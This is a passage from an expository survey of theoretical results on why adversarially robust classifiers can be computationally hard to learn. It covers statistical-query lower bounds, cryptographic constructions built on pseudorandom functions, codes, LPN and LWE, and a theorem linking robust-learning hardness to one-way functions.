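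An attacker with a budget above $b$ can erase the clue by changing $b$ to 0. A classifier $g$ that is robust to this attacker must therefore output 1 on $(0,y)$ whenever $(b,y)$ is an input with label 1. It must also output 0 on $(0,y)$ whenever that input has label 0. If a learner finds such a $g$, the rule that maps $y$ to $g(0,y)$ solves the original task, which has no label bit and is hard. The extra coordinate does not help an SQ learner find $g$, because the oracle already reports averages separately for each label.

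The robust classifier that ignores the label bit still exists, and order $d$ examples are still enough to identify it. So the hardness comes entirely from the underlying task, which the learner must now solve because the attacker has made the label bit unreliable.

### The theorem

The remaining choice is how large to make $m$ and $k$. Bubeck and colleagues set $m=d^{\Theta(\gamma)}$ for a small constant $\gamma$. The bound on $\kappa$ is useful only if $k\log m$ is small compared with $m\log d$, so $k/m$ can be at most about $\log d/\log m$, which is of order $1/\gamma$. The distance $\sqrt{k/m}$ then becomes $\sqrt{1/\gamma}$. For all sufficiently small $\gamma$ and $b$, they prove that there is a family of exponentially many tasks with these properties:

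- Almost all inputs have Euclidean norm $O(\sqrt d)$.
- Some classifier tolerates a budget of $\Omega(\sqrt{1/\gamma})$ with robust risk at most $2^{-d^{\Omega(\gamma)}}$, and $O(d)$ examples are enough to learn one with robust risk 0.01.
- A polynomial-time learner finds a linear classifier that is right on unaltered inputs.
- For every budget above $b$, an SQ learner needs at least $2^{d^{\Omega(1)}}$ queries to reach robust risk 0.01, even when the precision of each query is as fine as $2^{-d^{\Omega(\gamma)}}$.

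The bound holds even for learners that receive averages with exponentially fine precision, which no polynomial number of examples could provide. An SQ learner cannot efficiently find a classifier that tolerates a tiny change to the input, although one exists that tolerates a large constant change.

The tolerated distance is a large constant, but it is still small compared with the norm of the inputs. Bubeck and colleagues can raise it to nearly $\sqrt{\log d}$, but the bound then covers only less precise queries. When $d$ is a million, $\sqrt{\log d}$ is about 3.7, while a typical input has a norm of about 1,000. Their version for the $\ell_\infty$ norm multiplies every input by a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of $+1$s and $-1$s with perpendicular rows. This spreads each change over all coordinates, so the tolerated budgets stay the same, and the inputs have size $O(\sqrt{d\log d})$ in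 the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

### What the model leaves out

Nearest-neighbour classification copies the label of the closest training example instead of using averages over the data. Bubeck and colleagues expected it to fail too, because the distances from a new input to the examples of either label have almost the same distribution. They believed that every efficient algorithm fails but could not prove it. At the time, the only known problems with both exponential statistical-query (SQ) bounds and fast solutions involved linear equations over finite fields, whereas their task involves real numbers. They wrote that a fast algorithm for it would be a remarkable breakthrough.

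Within a few years, lattice algorithms solved a close relative of the task. In the simplest case Diakonikolas and Kane consider, the coordinate along one hidden direction $v$ is always an integer. Any $d+1$ examples $x_i$ in $d$ dimensions satisfy some linear relation $\sum_i c_ix_i=0$, so the unknown integers $v\cdot x_i$ satisfy the same relation. The LLL algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, which finds short integer combinations of vectors, recovers those integers, and solving linear equations then gives $v$. An extension lets the coordinate take values near any short known list of points, as long as the noise around each point is exponentially small in $d$. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) proves that $d+1$ examples are enough for several such problems and that $d-1$ are too few for any method.

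These algorithms do not solve the task of Bubeck and colleagues, because its bumps have width $1/m$, a small power of $1/d$, which is much wider than the algorithms allow. Gaussian elimination fails in a similar way when random errors flip some of the labels in the parity task, because the equations no longer hold exactly. Reyzin (2020) reports in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* that most researchers believe no efficient algorithm exists for this noisy task. Both known exceptions depend on nearly exact equations, so the blur is an important part of the construction.

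Still, an SQ bound alone does not prove hardness. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2024) shows that matching moments is enough for such a bound with a hidden direction or subspace. The result does not require blur, so it also applies to distributions on isolated points, including some that LLL handles easily. Other evidence comes from the sum-of-squares method, a hierarchy of increasingly large convex optimisation problems. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) proves that a substantial part of this hierarchy cannot rule out a hidden direction from fewer than about $d^{(M+1)/2}$ examples when $M$ moments match. LLL can beat such bounds too when there is no noise.

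Of the three open questions Bubeck and colleagues listed, they considered the most important to be whether a similar result holds for natural distributions. This is hard even to state, because nobody agrees on what the distribution of natural images is. They also asked, if some classifier is perfectly robust up to a distance $\Psi(d)$, how fast $\Psi$ must grow before a polynomial-time learner can find a classifier with robust risk $1/3$ at a budget of 1.

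They also asked whether the hardness extends beyond statistical queries. Bruna and colleagues answered this for a variant in which the sheets are equally spaced. They proved that an efficient algorithm for telling such data from a plain Gaussian would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating lattice problems in the worst case, which cryptographers believe to be hard. The result extends to many hidden directions, but it does not cover sheets at the roots of Hermite polynomials. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later tied the variant to learning with errors, the problem of solving noisy linear equations modulo an integer, on which much of lattice cryptography depends. In the 2019 version of their paper, Bubeck and colleagues, joined by Yin Tat Lee, added a second task that no efficient algorithm of any kind can learn robustly if a cryptographic assumption holds.

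## How does cryptography hide a robust classifier from every fast learner?

Cryptographic constructions extend the hardness results from statistical-query algorithms to every efficient algorithm, but they rely on an unproven assumption. Bubeck and colleagues gave the earliest one in their 2018 follow-up, and Degwekar and colleagues corrected and extended it a few months later. Their tasks all use the corrupted-input loss. In each task, a single fast attack reduces every classifier that an efficient learner could produce to coin-flip accuracy, up to a margin that shrinks faster than any power of $1/n$.

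### Random strings and pseudorandom ones

The simplest task uses a pseudorandom generator $G$ that stretches $n/2$ random bits into $n$ bits. Inputs with label 0 are strings of $n$ random bits, and inputs with label 1 are outputs of $G$ on a random seed. A fast classifier that beat chance would distinguish the outputs of $G$ from true randomness, which by definition no efficient algorithm can do. This holds even if everybody knows $G$. There is then nothing to learn, because the correct rule is to check whether the input is an output of $G$, but that check is too slow to run.

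With unlimited time, a classifier can list all $2^{n/2}$ outputs and answer 1 whenever the input lies within $\rho$ flips of one of them. An attacker who can flip at most $\rho$ bits can never fool it on a label-1 input, and can fool it on a label-0 input only if the original string lies within $2\rho$ flips of some output. Such strings are rare. For $n=1{,}000$ and $\rho=50$, at most $2^{469}$ strings lie within 100 flips of any given string, so at most $2^{969}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings lie within 100 flips of one of the $2^{500}$ outputs. A random string is therefore vulnerable with probability at most $2^{-31}$, less than one in a billion.

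Bubeck and colleagues state the tolerance as a Euclidean distance of order $\sqrt n$. Flipping $k$ bits moves a string by $\sqrt k$, so this tolerance allows a constant fraction of the bits to be flipped. They call such a classifier maximally robust, because no two strings of $n$ bits are more than $\sqrt n$ apart.

So far, the task is impossible for fast classifiers even without an attacker. Adding a label bit, as in the statistical-query construction, makes ordinary classification trivial, but an attacker can restore the original difficulty by setting that bit to 0. This is an example of the second explanation on Degwekar and colleagues' list, in which a robust classifier exists but no efficient procedure can compute its answers.

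### A trapdoor made of two primes

Bubeck and colleagues wanted a task in which the robust classifier is also fast, so they needed a generator with a trapdoor, which is secret information that lets someone recognise the generator's outputs. They chose the generator that Blum, Blum and Shub published in 1986. It works with squares modulo $N=pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are large primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Every square that shares no factor with $N$ has four square roots modulo $N$, and exactly one of them is itself a square.

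The generator starts from a random square and squares it repeatedly. It outputs the last number in full, along with the parity (odd or even) of each earlier number. Modulo $77=7\times11$, for example, the sequence might be 4, 16, 25, 9. The output is then 9, together with the parities of 25, 16 and 4.

Somebody who knows the factors can run the sequence backwards. The square roots of 9 modulo 77 are 3, 25, 52 and 74, and the previous term is the one that is itself a square. Modulo a prime $p$ that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, that root of $a$ is $a^{(p+1)/4}$. Modulo 7 this gives $2^2=4$, since 9 leaves remainder 2, and modulo 11 it gives $9^3=729$, which leaves remainder 3. The only number below 77 with remainders 4 and 3 is 25. Repeating the step gives 16 and then 4, and whoever knows the factors can compare the parities of these terms with the recorded ones. A random string of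 $k$ parity bits passes this test with probability at most $2^{-k}$.

Without the factors, the parities look like coin flips even to someone who sees the complete number. Bubeck and colleagues derive this from the quadratic residuosity assumption. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can decide whether a number is a square modulo $N$ without the factors of $N$, except in cases that a simple test settles.

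In their task, label-0 inputs are random strings and label-1 inputs are outputs of the generator for some unknown $N$. On the order of $n$ examples are enough to identify a good classifier, because the secret is about $n$ bits long, but no efficient learner can find one. Squaring requires only $N$, so anyone who knows $N$ can produce as many label-1 strings as they like. If a learner could turn such examples into a good classifier, someone who knew $N$ but not its factors could make the examples, run the learner and break the generator. Kearns and Valiant had earlier based the hardness of ordinary learning on public-key cryptography, an approach that Servedio distinguishes from arguments based on pseudorandomness. As before, each input also contains a bit that gives its label. This makes ordinary learning easy, and the adversary attacks by changing only that bit.

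### The correction

Bubeck and colleagues described two classifiers for this task, although they stated that a single one was both fast and maximally robust. The classifier that searches for the nearest output of the generator tolerates changes to a constant fraction of the bits, but it takes exponential time. The classifier that uses the factors is fast, but it needs the number intact, because flipping a single bit produces a different number whose roots have unrelated parities.

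Degwekar and colleagues pointed this out and described what a classifier that knows the factors can still do. If the attacker flips at most $c$ bits, the classifier can run the test on every string within $c$ flips of its input. There are about $n^c$ such strings, which is polynomial only when $c$ is a constant. Flips among the parity bits do little harm, since the classifier can count mismatches instead of requiring a perfect match, but flips in the complete number can take many trials to repair. If that number has 2,048 bits, repairing one flip takes 2,049 trials, three takes about 1.4 billion, and ten takes more than $10^{26}$.

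Nobody has proved that a better classifier is impossible. Degwekar and colleagues list as an open problem whether the factors allow a fast classifier to tolerate any growing number of flips. They connect this to a harder-looking case, in which the attacker erases the complete number and leaves only the parities. In the example, this would take 2,048 flips. Cryptographers had already been asking a similar question about a related generator by Micali and Schnorr, which never outputs a complete number. That question matters in practice because an international standard recommends particular values of $N$ for the generator, and documents suggest that the US National Security Agency chose them and so could know their factors.

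Davis, Green and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibility of a Backdoor in the Micali-Schnorr Generator*, tried to determine whether knowing the factors of $N$ is enough to break the generator. They proved that the design stays secure if its central step, raising a number to a power modulo $N$, is replaced with a random permutation that everybody can invert. An attack would therefore have to exploit the algebra of that step, not just the ability to undo it. They found exploitable versions of related generators but left the main question unsolved.

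The correction does not affect the hardness result. An attacker can still defeat every efficient learner with one flip, while a fast classifier that tolerates any fixed number of flips exists. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) cites the task as strong evidence that no general method converts efficient ordinary learners into efficient robust ones, and a small attack budget is enough for that conclusion. The larger claim can also be repaired simply by encoding every string in the task with an error-correcting code. A classifier can then decode its input, which undoes the attacker's flips, and apply the factoring test to the original string.

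### A pseudorandom function inside a code

Once a code protects the input, the two primes are no longer necessary. Degwekar and colleagues start from a task by Kearns and Valiant that uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$ with a secret key $k$. The inputs with label 0 are $(x,F_k(x))$ and those with label 1 are $(x,1-F_k(x))$, where $x$ is a random string. Anyone with the key can classify an input by evaluating $F_k$ once. However, flipping the last bit turns an input with one label into an input with the other, so no classifier is robust. Degwekar and colleagues therefore encode the whole string with an error-correcting code $C$ and put a label bit in front:

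$$\text{label 0: } \big(0,\;C(x,F_k(x))\big),\qquad \text{label 1: } \big(1,\;C(x,1-F_k(x))\big).$$

The robust classifier ignores the label bit and decodes the rest of the input to recover $x$ and a bit $c$. It outputs 0 if $c=F_k(x)$ and 1 otherwise. If the code corrects $m/8$ errors in codewords of length $m$, the classifier tolerates $m/8$ flips.

Suppose that $m=1{,}024$ and that $x$ and $k$ have 100 bits each. The code encodes the 101 bits of $(x,c)$ as a 1,024-bit string. Even if an attacker flips any 128 bits of that string, the classifier with the key recovers $x$ and $c$, so it never errs. As in the earlier calculation for 100-bit keys, about 7,400 examples are enough to identify a key whose classifier has robust risk below 1%.

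Now suppose that an efficient learner has produced the classifier and that the attacker may flip only one bit. The attacker sets the label bit to 0, which changes nothing on label-0 inputs and takes one flip on label-1 inputs. Suppose the learned classifier $h$ still guessed the label with probability $1/2+\gamma$. It would then be possible to predict $F_k$ at a new point $x$ as follows:

1. Choose a bit $c$ at random and compute the string $(0,C(x,c))$. This has the same distribution as an input after the attack, because $c$ equals $F_k(x)$ half the time.
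2. Run $h$ on the string. If it answers 0, predict that $F_k(x)=c$. If it answers 1, predict $1-c$.

The prediction is right exactly when $h$ is right, so it succeeds with probability $1/2+\gamma$. Each training example is easy to make from a known value of $F_k$ by choosing a random label and encoding the matching bit. The procedure therefore uses values of the function at some points to predict it at others. No efficient procedure can do this noticeably better than chance for a pseudorandom function, so $\gamma$ must be tiny.

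This needs only one-way functions, which are enough to build $F_k$. The learner fails for a randomly chosen key, not just for a few keys. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) notes that cryptographic assumptions give bounds stronger in this sense than necessary, since one hard rule is enough to show that a class is hard to learn.

Better codes raise the tolerance from $m/8$ to almost $m/4$. Degwekar and colleagues also suggest, without writing out a construction, that it could reach almost $m/2$ if the decoder returned a short list of candidates and the function supplied $n$ bits to check them. But a tolerance of almost $m/2$ cannot hold against an attacker who may make any change within the budget. The encoded strings look like encodings of random messages, so a label-0 input and a label-1 input differ on average in at most about half of their positions. A string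 midway between two such inputs is only about $m/4$ flips from each, and no classifier can give it both labels.

The ordinary learner in this task learns little beyond the label bit. It cannot even generate a fresh input, because that would require the value of $F_k$ at a new point. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the hardness comes from the underlying problem rather than the altered inputs, as it does in the statistical-query task.

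### A function that nobody can compute quickly

The robust classifier is fast because it uses the pseudorandom function's key. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) replaces the pseudorandom function with a keyless function $g$ that is hard on average, meaning that no fast algorithm predicts $g(z)$ for a random $z$ noticeably better than chance. Each input consists of $z$ and one extra coordinate equal to $\varepsilon g(z)$, and the label is $g(z)$. An attacker who may change each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can erase the extra one. The classifier then has to compute $g(z)$ from $z$, so no fast classifier does noticeably better than chance under this attack.

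Such functions exist without any cryptographic assumption, because there are far more functions than fast programs. For example, there are fewer than $2^{2\times10^9}$ circuits that map 100 bits to one bit with up to $2^{25}$ gates (about 34 million). By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a fixed circuit agrees with a random function on more than a fraction $1/2+2^{-25}$ of the inputs is at most $e^{-2^{51}}$, where $2^{51}$ is about $2\times10^{15}$. The sum of these probabilities over all the circuits is still almost zero, so for nearly every function on 100 bits, no circuit of this size exceeds that level of agreement. This does not bear on whether P equals NP, because a random $g$ has no fast program for computing or checking its values.

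Degwekar, Nakkiran and colleagues combined this idea with the code. Their inputs are $(0,C(x,g(x)))$ and $(1,C(x,1-g(x)))$. A classifier with unlimited time can decode the string, compute $g$ and tolerate $m/8$ flips. Once the attacker sets the label bit to 0, no polynomial-time classifier beats chance, even one designed with unlimited time.

However, nobody can generate the examples quickly either, because that also requires $g$. Degwekar and colleagues solve this with a one-way permutation $f$, a one-way function that maps $n$-bit strings onto themselves without collisions. They pair it with a hard-core bit $b(x)$, which is easy to compute from $x$ but looks like a coin flip to an efficient algorithm that sees only $f(x)$. The task then uses $(f(x),b(x))$ instead of $(x,g(x))$. Whoever generates the examples picks $x$ first and can easily compute both parts, but a classifier sees only $f(x)$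 and would have to invert $f$ to find the bit.

The construction also works for narrower notions of "fast". Nakkiran suggests choosing a $g$ that is hard only for neural networks up to a certain size. Networks within that limit could then classify unaltered inputs perfectly but not robustly, while a larger network might do both. In that case, the remedy would be a bigger model rather than a better training algorithm.

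Nakkiran also shows that the clue need not be in one conspicuous place. In his full version, every coordinate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the differences between paired coordinates carry the information. In one group of $n$ pairs, the two members are equal if $g(z)=0$ and differ by $2\varepsilon$ if $g(z)=1$, where values that pass 1 wrap around to 0. In a second group, the members of the $i$-th pair differ by 0 or $1/2$, depending on the $i$-th bit of $z$.

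An attacker who moves every coordinate by at most $\varepsilon<1/8$ can close all the gaps of $2\varepsilon$ but cannot hide the gaps of $1/2$. Random noise of the same size does almost no damage, because with many pairs some gap nearly always stays at least $2\varepsilon$ wide, and noise alone cannot create one that wide. This fits Nakkiran's observation that in practice it is easy to train classifiers that withstand random noise but hard to train ones that withstand an attacker.

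### Codewords and their mirror images

The constructions so far add a clue to a hard problem. Degwekar and colleagues also give a task that needs no added clue, and in which the learner can find out everything about the unaltered inputs. The task uses a random linear code, whose codewords are all the sums modulo 2 of subsets of $n$ random strings of length $m=8n$. Label-0 inputs are random codewords, and label-1 inputs are random codewords with every bit inverted.

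Without an attacker this is easy. Adding a label-0 input to any other input gives an input with the same label as the other one. A learner with slightly more than $n$ examples of each label can therefore generate as many new ones as it needs, and it can use Gaussian elimination to check whether a given string is a codeword.

The attacker flips $t$ positions chosen at random. Under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, no efficient algorithm can then tell the result from a uniformly random string, even given the code. Inverting every bit of a uniformly random string gives another uniformly random string, so noisy inputs with label 1 look just as random. A fast learner therefore cannot tell the two labels apart.

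Generating inputs and classifying them robustly are different problems here. Every example lies exactly on the code or its mirror image, and knowing the code is enough to produce and recognise such strings. An attacked input lies on neither, so the classifier has to work out which one it came from. More examples do not help, because the learner already knows the code.

Decoding gets harder as the noise rate $r=t/m$ grows. A learner can pick $n$ positions at random and, if none of them contains an error, recover the codeword by Gaussian elimination. The chance that all $n$ are error-free is about $e^{-rn}$. At $r=(\ln n)/n$ this is $1/n$, so about $n$ attempts are enough. At $r=1/\sqrt n$ it is $e^{-\sqrt n}$, so the method takes longer than polynomial time. Two ranges of noise above the easy one give different results.

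#### About $\sqrt m$ flips

In this range, Degwekar and colleagues can build the code around a trapdoor. A check is a set of positions whose bits add up to an even number in every codeword. They choose $n$ secret checks that each contain exactly $t$ positions, where $t$ is an odd number just below $\sqrt n/3$. With overwhelming probability, each position then appears in at most $t$ of the checks. The code is the set of strings that satisfy both these secret checks and $n$ random ones. An ordinary description of the code does not reveal the secret checks, because it can list the $n$ random checks and $n$ sums, each adding one secret check to a random combination of the random ones. The secret check acts as the noise in each sum, so the whole list looks random under the LPN assumption.

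Someone who knows the secret checks can classify an input by counting how many come out odd and outputting 0 if fewer than half do. No checks are odd for an unaltered codeword, and all are odd for an inverted one because each check contains an odd number of positions. One flip affects at most $t$ checks, so $\sqrt n$ flips affect at most $t\sqrt n$, which is less than $n/3$.

For example, when $n=3{,}600$, the strings have 28,800 bits, $t$ is 19, and the attacker may flip 60 bits. These flips change at most $60\times19=1{,}140$ checks, so after the attack a label-0 input has at most 1,140 odd checks and a label-1 input has at least 2,460. The threshold of 1,800 separates the two cases.

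If the LPN assumption holds, a learner without the secret checks cannot beat chance, because the attacker's random flips hide the codeword in the same way that the sums hide the checks. Degwekar and colleagues take this argument from the security proof of Alekhnovich's public-key encryption scheme. But the secret would not be safe at $n=3{,}600$. Bringing the 7,200 checks into a standard reduced form exposes a secret check whenever exactly one of its $t=19$ positions falls among 7,200 randomly selected ones. The probability of this is about 2.7%, so a single attempt would expose almost a hundred secret checks. The probability falls roughly as $(3/4)^t$, and $n$ has to reach the hundreds of thousands, with strings of millions of bits, before this method becomes infeasible.

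#### A constant fraction of flips

The trapdoor stops working at larger noise. If the attacker flips each position with probability 0.1, a check on $t$ positions still comes out right with probability only $0.8^t/2$ above one half. For $n=300{,}000$, $t$ is 181 and this excess is about $10^{-18}$, far too small to detect with 300,000 checks.

Degwekar and colleagues conjecture that no other trapdoor works either. Their assumption, LPN with preprocessing, is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish codewords with a constant fraction of random errors from random bits, even given polynomial-length advice computed from the code in unlimited time. A fast robust classifier would itself be advice of this kind, so none exists if the assumption holds. The corresponding decoding problem is NP-hard in the worst case, but its hardness for random codes is a conjecture stronger than plain LPN.

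A slow robust classifier exists for $0.1m$ flips. It finds the nearest codeword or inverted codeword, and it can fail only if some codeword lies within $0.2m$ flips of the inverse of another. The difference between those two codewords would be a codeword with at least $0.8m$ ones. There are $2^n$ codewords, and at most $2^{0.722m}$ of the $2^m$ possible strings have at least that many ones, so with $m=8n$ the probability that a random code contains such a codeword is at most about $2^{-1.2n}$.

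#### The same task with larger numbers

Degwekar and colleagues repeat both constructions with learning with errors (LWE), where the arithmetic is modulo a large integer $q$ instead of 2. The inputs are now lists of $m$ numbers modulo $q$, and label-1 inputs have $q/2$ added to every entry. The attacker may change every entry, and the budget limits the largest change to any entry. The trapdoor is now a set of checks with coefficients 0 and 1 instead of the sparse checks. If no entry changes by more than $q/(4m)$, the result of a check changes by at most $q/4$, so the checks can still separate the labels. When the attacker may change entries by up to $q/10$, no fast robust classifier exists under an LWE version of the preprocessing assumption. Unlike the binary version, this one needs no separate assumption about how the code looks to hide the trapdoor, because Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan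 showed how to generate a code and its trapdoor together so that the code is almost perfectly random.

Degwekar and colleagues consider these tasks more natural than the one with the pseudorandom function, though they admit that this is subjective. The tasks did exist in coding theory and cryptography long before anyone studied adversarial examples. But the attack on them is random noise, which Nakkiran says real classifiers handle well.

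In the table, the "tolerated change" is the budget for the best robust classifier that the constructions provide, whether fast or slow.

| Task | Assumption | Tolerated change | Attack on learned classifiers | Does a fast robust classifier exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random against pseudorandom strings, with a label bit | One-way functions | About 5% of the bits | One flip | No |
| Blum-Blum-Shub outputs, with a label bit | Quadratic residuosity | A constant fraction of the bits (slow classifier) | One flip | Yes, for any constant number of flips; unknown beyond that |
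| Pseudorandom function inside a code | One-way functions | $m/8$ flips | One flip | Yes |
| Average-case hard function inside a code | None; a one-way permutation if the examples must be easy to generate | $m/8$ flips | One flip | No |
| Codewords against inverted codewords, low noise | LPN | Order $\sqrt m$ flips | Order $\sqrt m$ random flips | Yes |
| Codewords against inverted codewords, high noise | LPN with preprocessing | $0.1m$ flips | Order $m$ random flips | No |
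| Lists of numbers modulo $q$, low noise | LWE | $q/(4m)$ per entry | Small random changes to every entry | Yes |
| Lists of numbers modulo $q$, high noise | LWE with preprocessing | $q/10$ per entry | Random changes of up to $q/10$ per entry | No |

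## Does every such hard task contain cryptography?

Cryptographers built nearly all of these tasks on cryptographic assumptions, so someone who trains classifiers on photographs could dismiss them as contrived. But Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task that is hard to learn robustly, in the same strong sense as their own examples, yields a one-way function, even if nobody designed it with cryptography in mind. They call this a win-win result, because either an efficient learner finds a robust classifier or cryptographers gain a new one-way function.

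### From a hard task to a one-way function

The theorem makes two assumptions about a task with labels 0 and 1:

- Some classifier $R$ is robust. For each label, with probability at least 0.9 over a random input, $R$ is right on every altered version within the budget.
- One efficient attacker $P$ defeats every efficient learner. When $P$ alters a random input with a random label, the learned classifier gives the right label with probability at most 0.6.

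Let $X_0$ be the distribution of label-0 inputs after $P$ has altered them, and let $X_1$ be the same for label 1. $R$ outputs 1 on at least 90% of $X_1$ and at most 10% of $X_0$. The total variation distance between $X_0$ and $X_1$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, is therefore at least 0.8. But no efficient algorithm can reliably tell $X_0$ from $X_1$, even with as many examples as it has time to read, because such an algorithm would be a learned classifier that withstands $P$. $R$ may be slow, since the proof requires only that it exists.

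Cryptographers have long known that such a pair of distributions gives a one-way function. Suppose an efficient program, the sampler, turns a label $b$ and a string $r$ of random bits into an input with that label. Let $f(b,r)$ be the result of running the sampler and then $P$. This function is easy to compute. Anyone who could invert it could find a label and random bits that produce a given altered input, and so classify that input.

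The difficulty is that $X_0$ and $X_1$ may overlap. An altered input can then come from either label, and an inverter might always return the wrong one. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby solved this problem in 1989. They showed that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can find not just some preimage of $f$ but a nearly uniformly random one. If an altered input $z$ came from label 1 with probability $p(z)$, a random preimage has label 1 with the same probability, so it matches the true label with probability $p(z)^2+(1-p(z))^2$. For distributions at total variation distance $\Delta$, the average over $z$ is

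$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(2p(z)-1)^2\big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Delta^2,$$

because $\Delta=\mathbb E\,|2p(z)-1|$. With $\Delta=0.8$, this is 0.82, well above the 0.6 that efficient learners can reach. The contradiction shows that one-way functions exist. Drawing many random preimages and taking the majority label brings the accuracy close to 0.9, so any fixed gap between $R$ and the best efficient learner is enough.

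If the task depends on a secret key, the function also takes the key as an argument, and its output includes a training set for that key. The classifier in the proof stores the training set and runs the inverter on it together with each new input. This works only if the training set contains enough information for a learner with unlimited time to determine the label, which the sample bound for finite lists guarantees.

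### Public-key encryption

Under further conditions, the task also gives a way to send secret messages. To send a bit $b$, the sender takes a fresh input with label $b$, applies $P$ and transmits the result. The receiver, who knows $R$, recovers the label, but an eavesdropper faces the same problem as a learner.

In the task with codewords and inverted codewords at low noise, the public key is a training set and the private key is the collection of secret checks.

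Degwekar and colleagues name two properties that a hard task may lack. The sender must be able to generate fresh inputs, which is impossible in the task that uses a pseudorandom function. The receiver must be able to create the task together with its robust classifier, and natural tasks may not allow this. The classifier must also be fast, since the receiver has to run it. With the constants above, the encryption is weak because the receiver may misread one bit in ten and an eavesdropper may correctly guess 60% of the bits.

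### Hard tasks that the theorem does not cover

The theorem applies only to tasks whose examples a fast program can generate. Degwekar and colleagues mention this condition in their outline of the proof but leave it out of the formal statement. Their task based on an average-case hard function fails the condition, but it meets both formal assumptions without relying on anything unproven. If the theorem covered this task, it would prove that one-way functions exist and therefore that P does not equal NP.

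The sampler also explains why the theorem yields a one-way function and not just a problem that is hard on average. It chooses a label and then makes an input to match, so it produces a hard question together with its answer. Degwekar and colleagues note that a one-way function requires generating both, while average-case hardness requires generating only the hard questions.

The proof, however, depends on a single attacker defeating every learner. The distributions $X_0$ and $X_1$ have to be fixed before anyone chooses a learner. This is a strong condition, because the learner may know $P$, apply it to its own training data and learn from the results.

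The proof does not cover an attacker who looks for each classifier's weak points, because each classifier then faces a different pair of distributions and there is no single function $f$. For example, in the class that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro used against proper learners, no fixed altered input fools more than one classifier.

Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against such tailored attacks implies one-way functions, but an argument from game theory gives them a partial substitute. For every time limit $T$, one attacker defeats all opponents running in time $T$, but this attacker itself needs time polynomial in $T$. If it takes $T^2$ steps and $T$ is a million, computing $f$ would take $10^{12}$ steps, and the argument would guarantee only that $f$ resists inverters limited to $10^6$ steps, which does not make $f$ one-way. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in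 *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, also start from one attack that fools all efficient defenders, and they too obtain a cryptographic primitive. Conversely, when a classifier is safe because its attacker has limited time, *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) shows that some computational hardness is necessary but leaves open whether one-way functions follow.

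The theorem also does not cover polynomial gaps. If ordinary training takes $n^2$ steps and robust training takes $n^6$, both count as efficient. But for $n=10{,}000$ and a billion steps per second, the first takes a tenth of a second and the second about 32 million years.

### Hardness from weaker assumptions

Worst-case hardness can also fall outside the theorem. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that robust learning on bit strings is computationally hard if any problem is hard in the ordinary PAC model. In that model, different learners may fail on different rules and distributions, so such hardness need not provide the fixed pair $X_0$ and $X_1$.

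It therefore matters whether ordinary learning can be hard for reasons unrelated to cryptography. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* surveys the known results. For proper learners, many hardness results need only the assumption that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised algorithm, as in the colouring example. For improper learners that may use any polynomial number of examples, all known results rely on cryptographic assumptions or on more general assumptions about average-case problems. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found a reason for this in 2008, showing that basing such a result on NP-hardness through certain standard kinds of reduction would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on top of NP that most theorists believe does not collapse.

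The 2025 work avoids this barrier by limiting the number of examples. Its hard class comes from satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables makes a logical formula true. The class has one rule for each formula $\varphi$. An input consists of a formula and a position $i$. If the formula is $\varphi$, the rule outputs the $i$-th bit of an error-correcting encoding of $\varphi$'s first satisfying assignment. It outputs 0 on all other inputs, and on every input if $\varphi$ has no satisfying assignment.

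One example with label 1 reveals $\varphi$, and a slow learner can then search for the assignment. With a number of examples proportional to $n$, a fast learner sees most bits of the encoding and needs no search. But a fast learner that needed only $m$ examples could be used to solve satisfiability:

1. Take a formula $\varphi$ and choose $m$ random positions.
2. Try all $2^m$ ways of labelling these $m$ inputs, and run the learner on each.
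3. Decode the answers that each learned classifier gives on $\varphi$, and check whether the resulting assignment satisfies the formula.

If the formula has a satisfying assignment, one of the labellings is correct, and with high probability the learner produces a classifier that reveals the assignment. Trying every labelling takes about a million runs for $m=20$. When $m$ grows like $\log n$, the number of runs is polynomial, so no efficient learner can succeed with so few examples unless satisfiability is easy.

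This hardness does not depend on cryptography, and it holds against improper learners. But it disappears once the learner has enough data, whereas a task that satisfies the theorem's conditions stays hard with any polynomial number of examples. So NP-hardness has not yet produced an ordinary learning problem that could replace cryptography in the tasks with hidden robust classifiers.

### Is image recognition a plausible source of cryptography?

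Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if a natural task such as classifying images yielded public-key encryption, or even one-way functions. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient learner can find one, and researchers have not yet discovered the right algorithm.

The optimistic reading depends on how surprising it would be for a natural task to produce cryptography. The theorem alone does not establish that reading, because most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, and a natural task that produced one would contradict nothing. Surprise seems justified for public-key encryption, because all the well-studied schemes use a few kinds of highly structured problem. The case is less clear for one-way functions, because the ciphers and hash functions in everyday use mostly scramble bits over many rounds and have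 little of this structure. The theorem guarantees only a one-way function unless the task meets the additional conditions for encryption.

People's ability to recognise pictures doesn't settle the question either, because much of the learning may have happened during evolution, and nobody knows how much computation that took.

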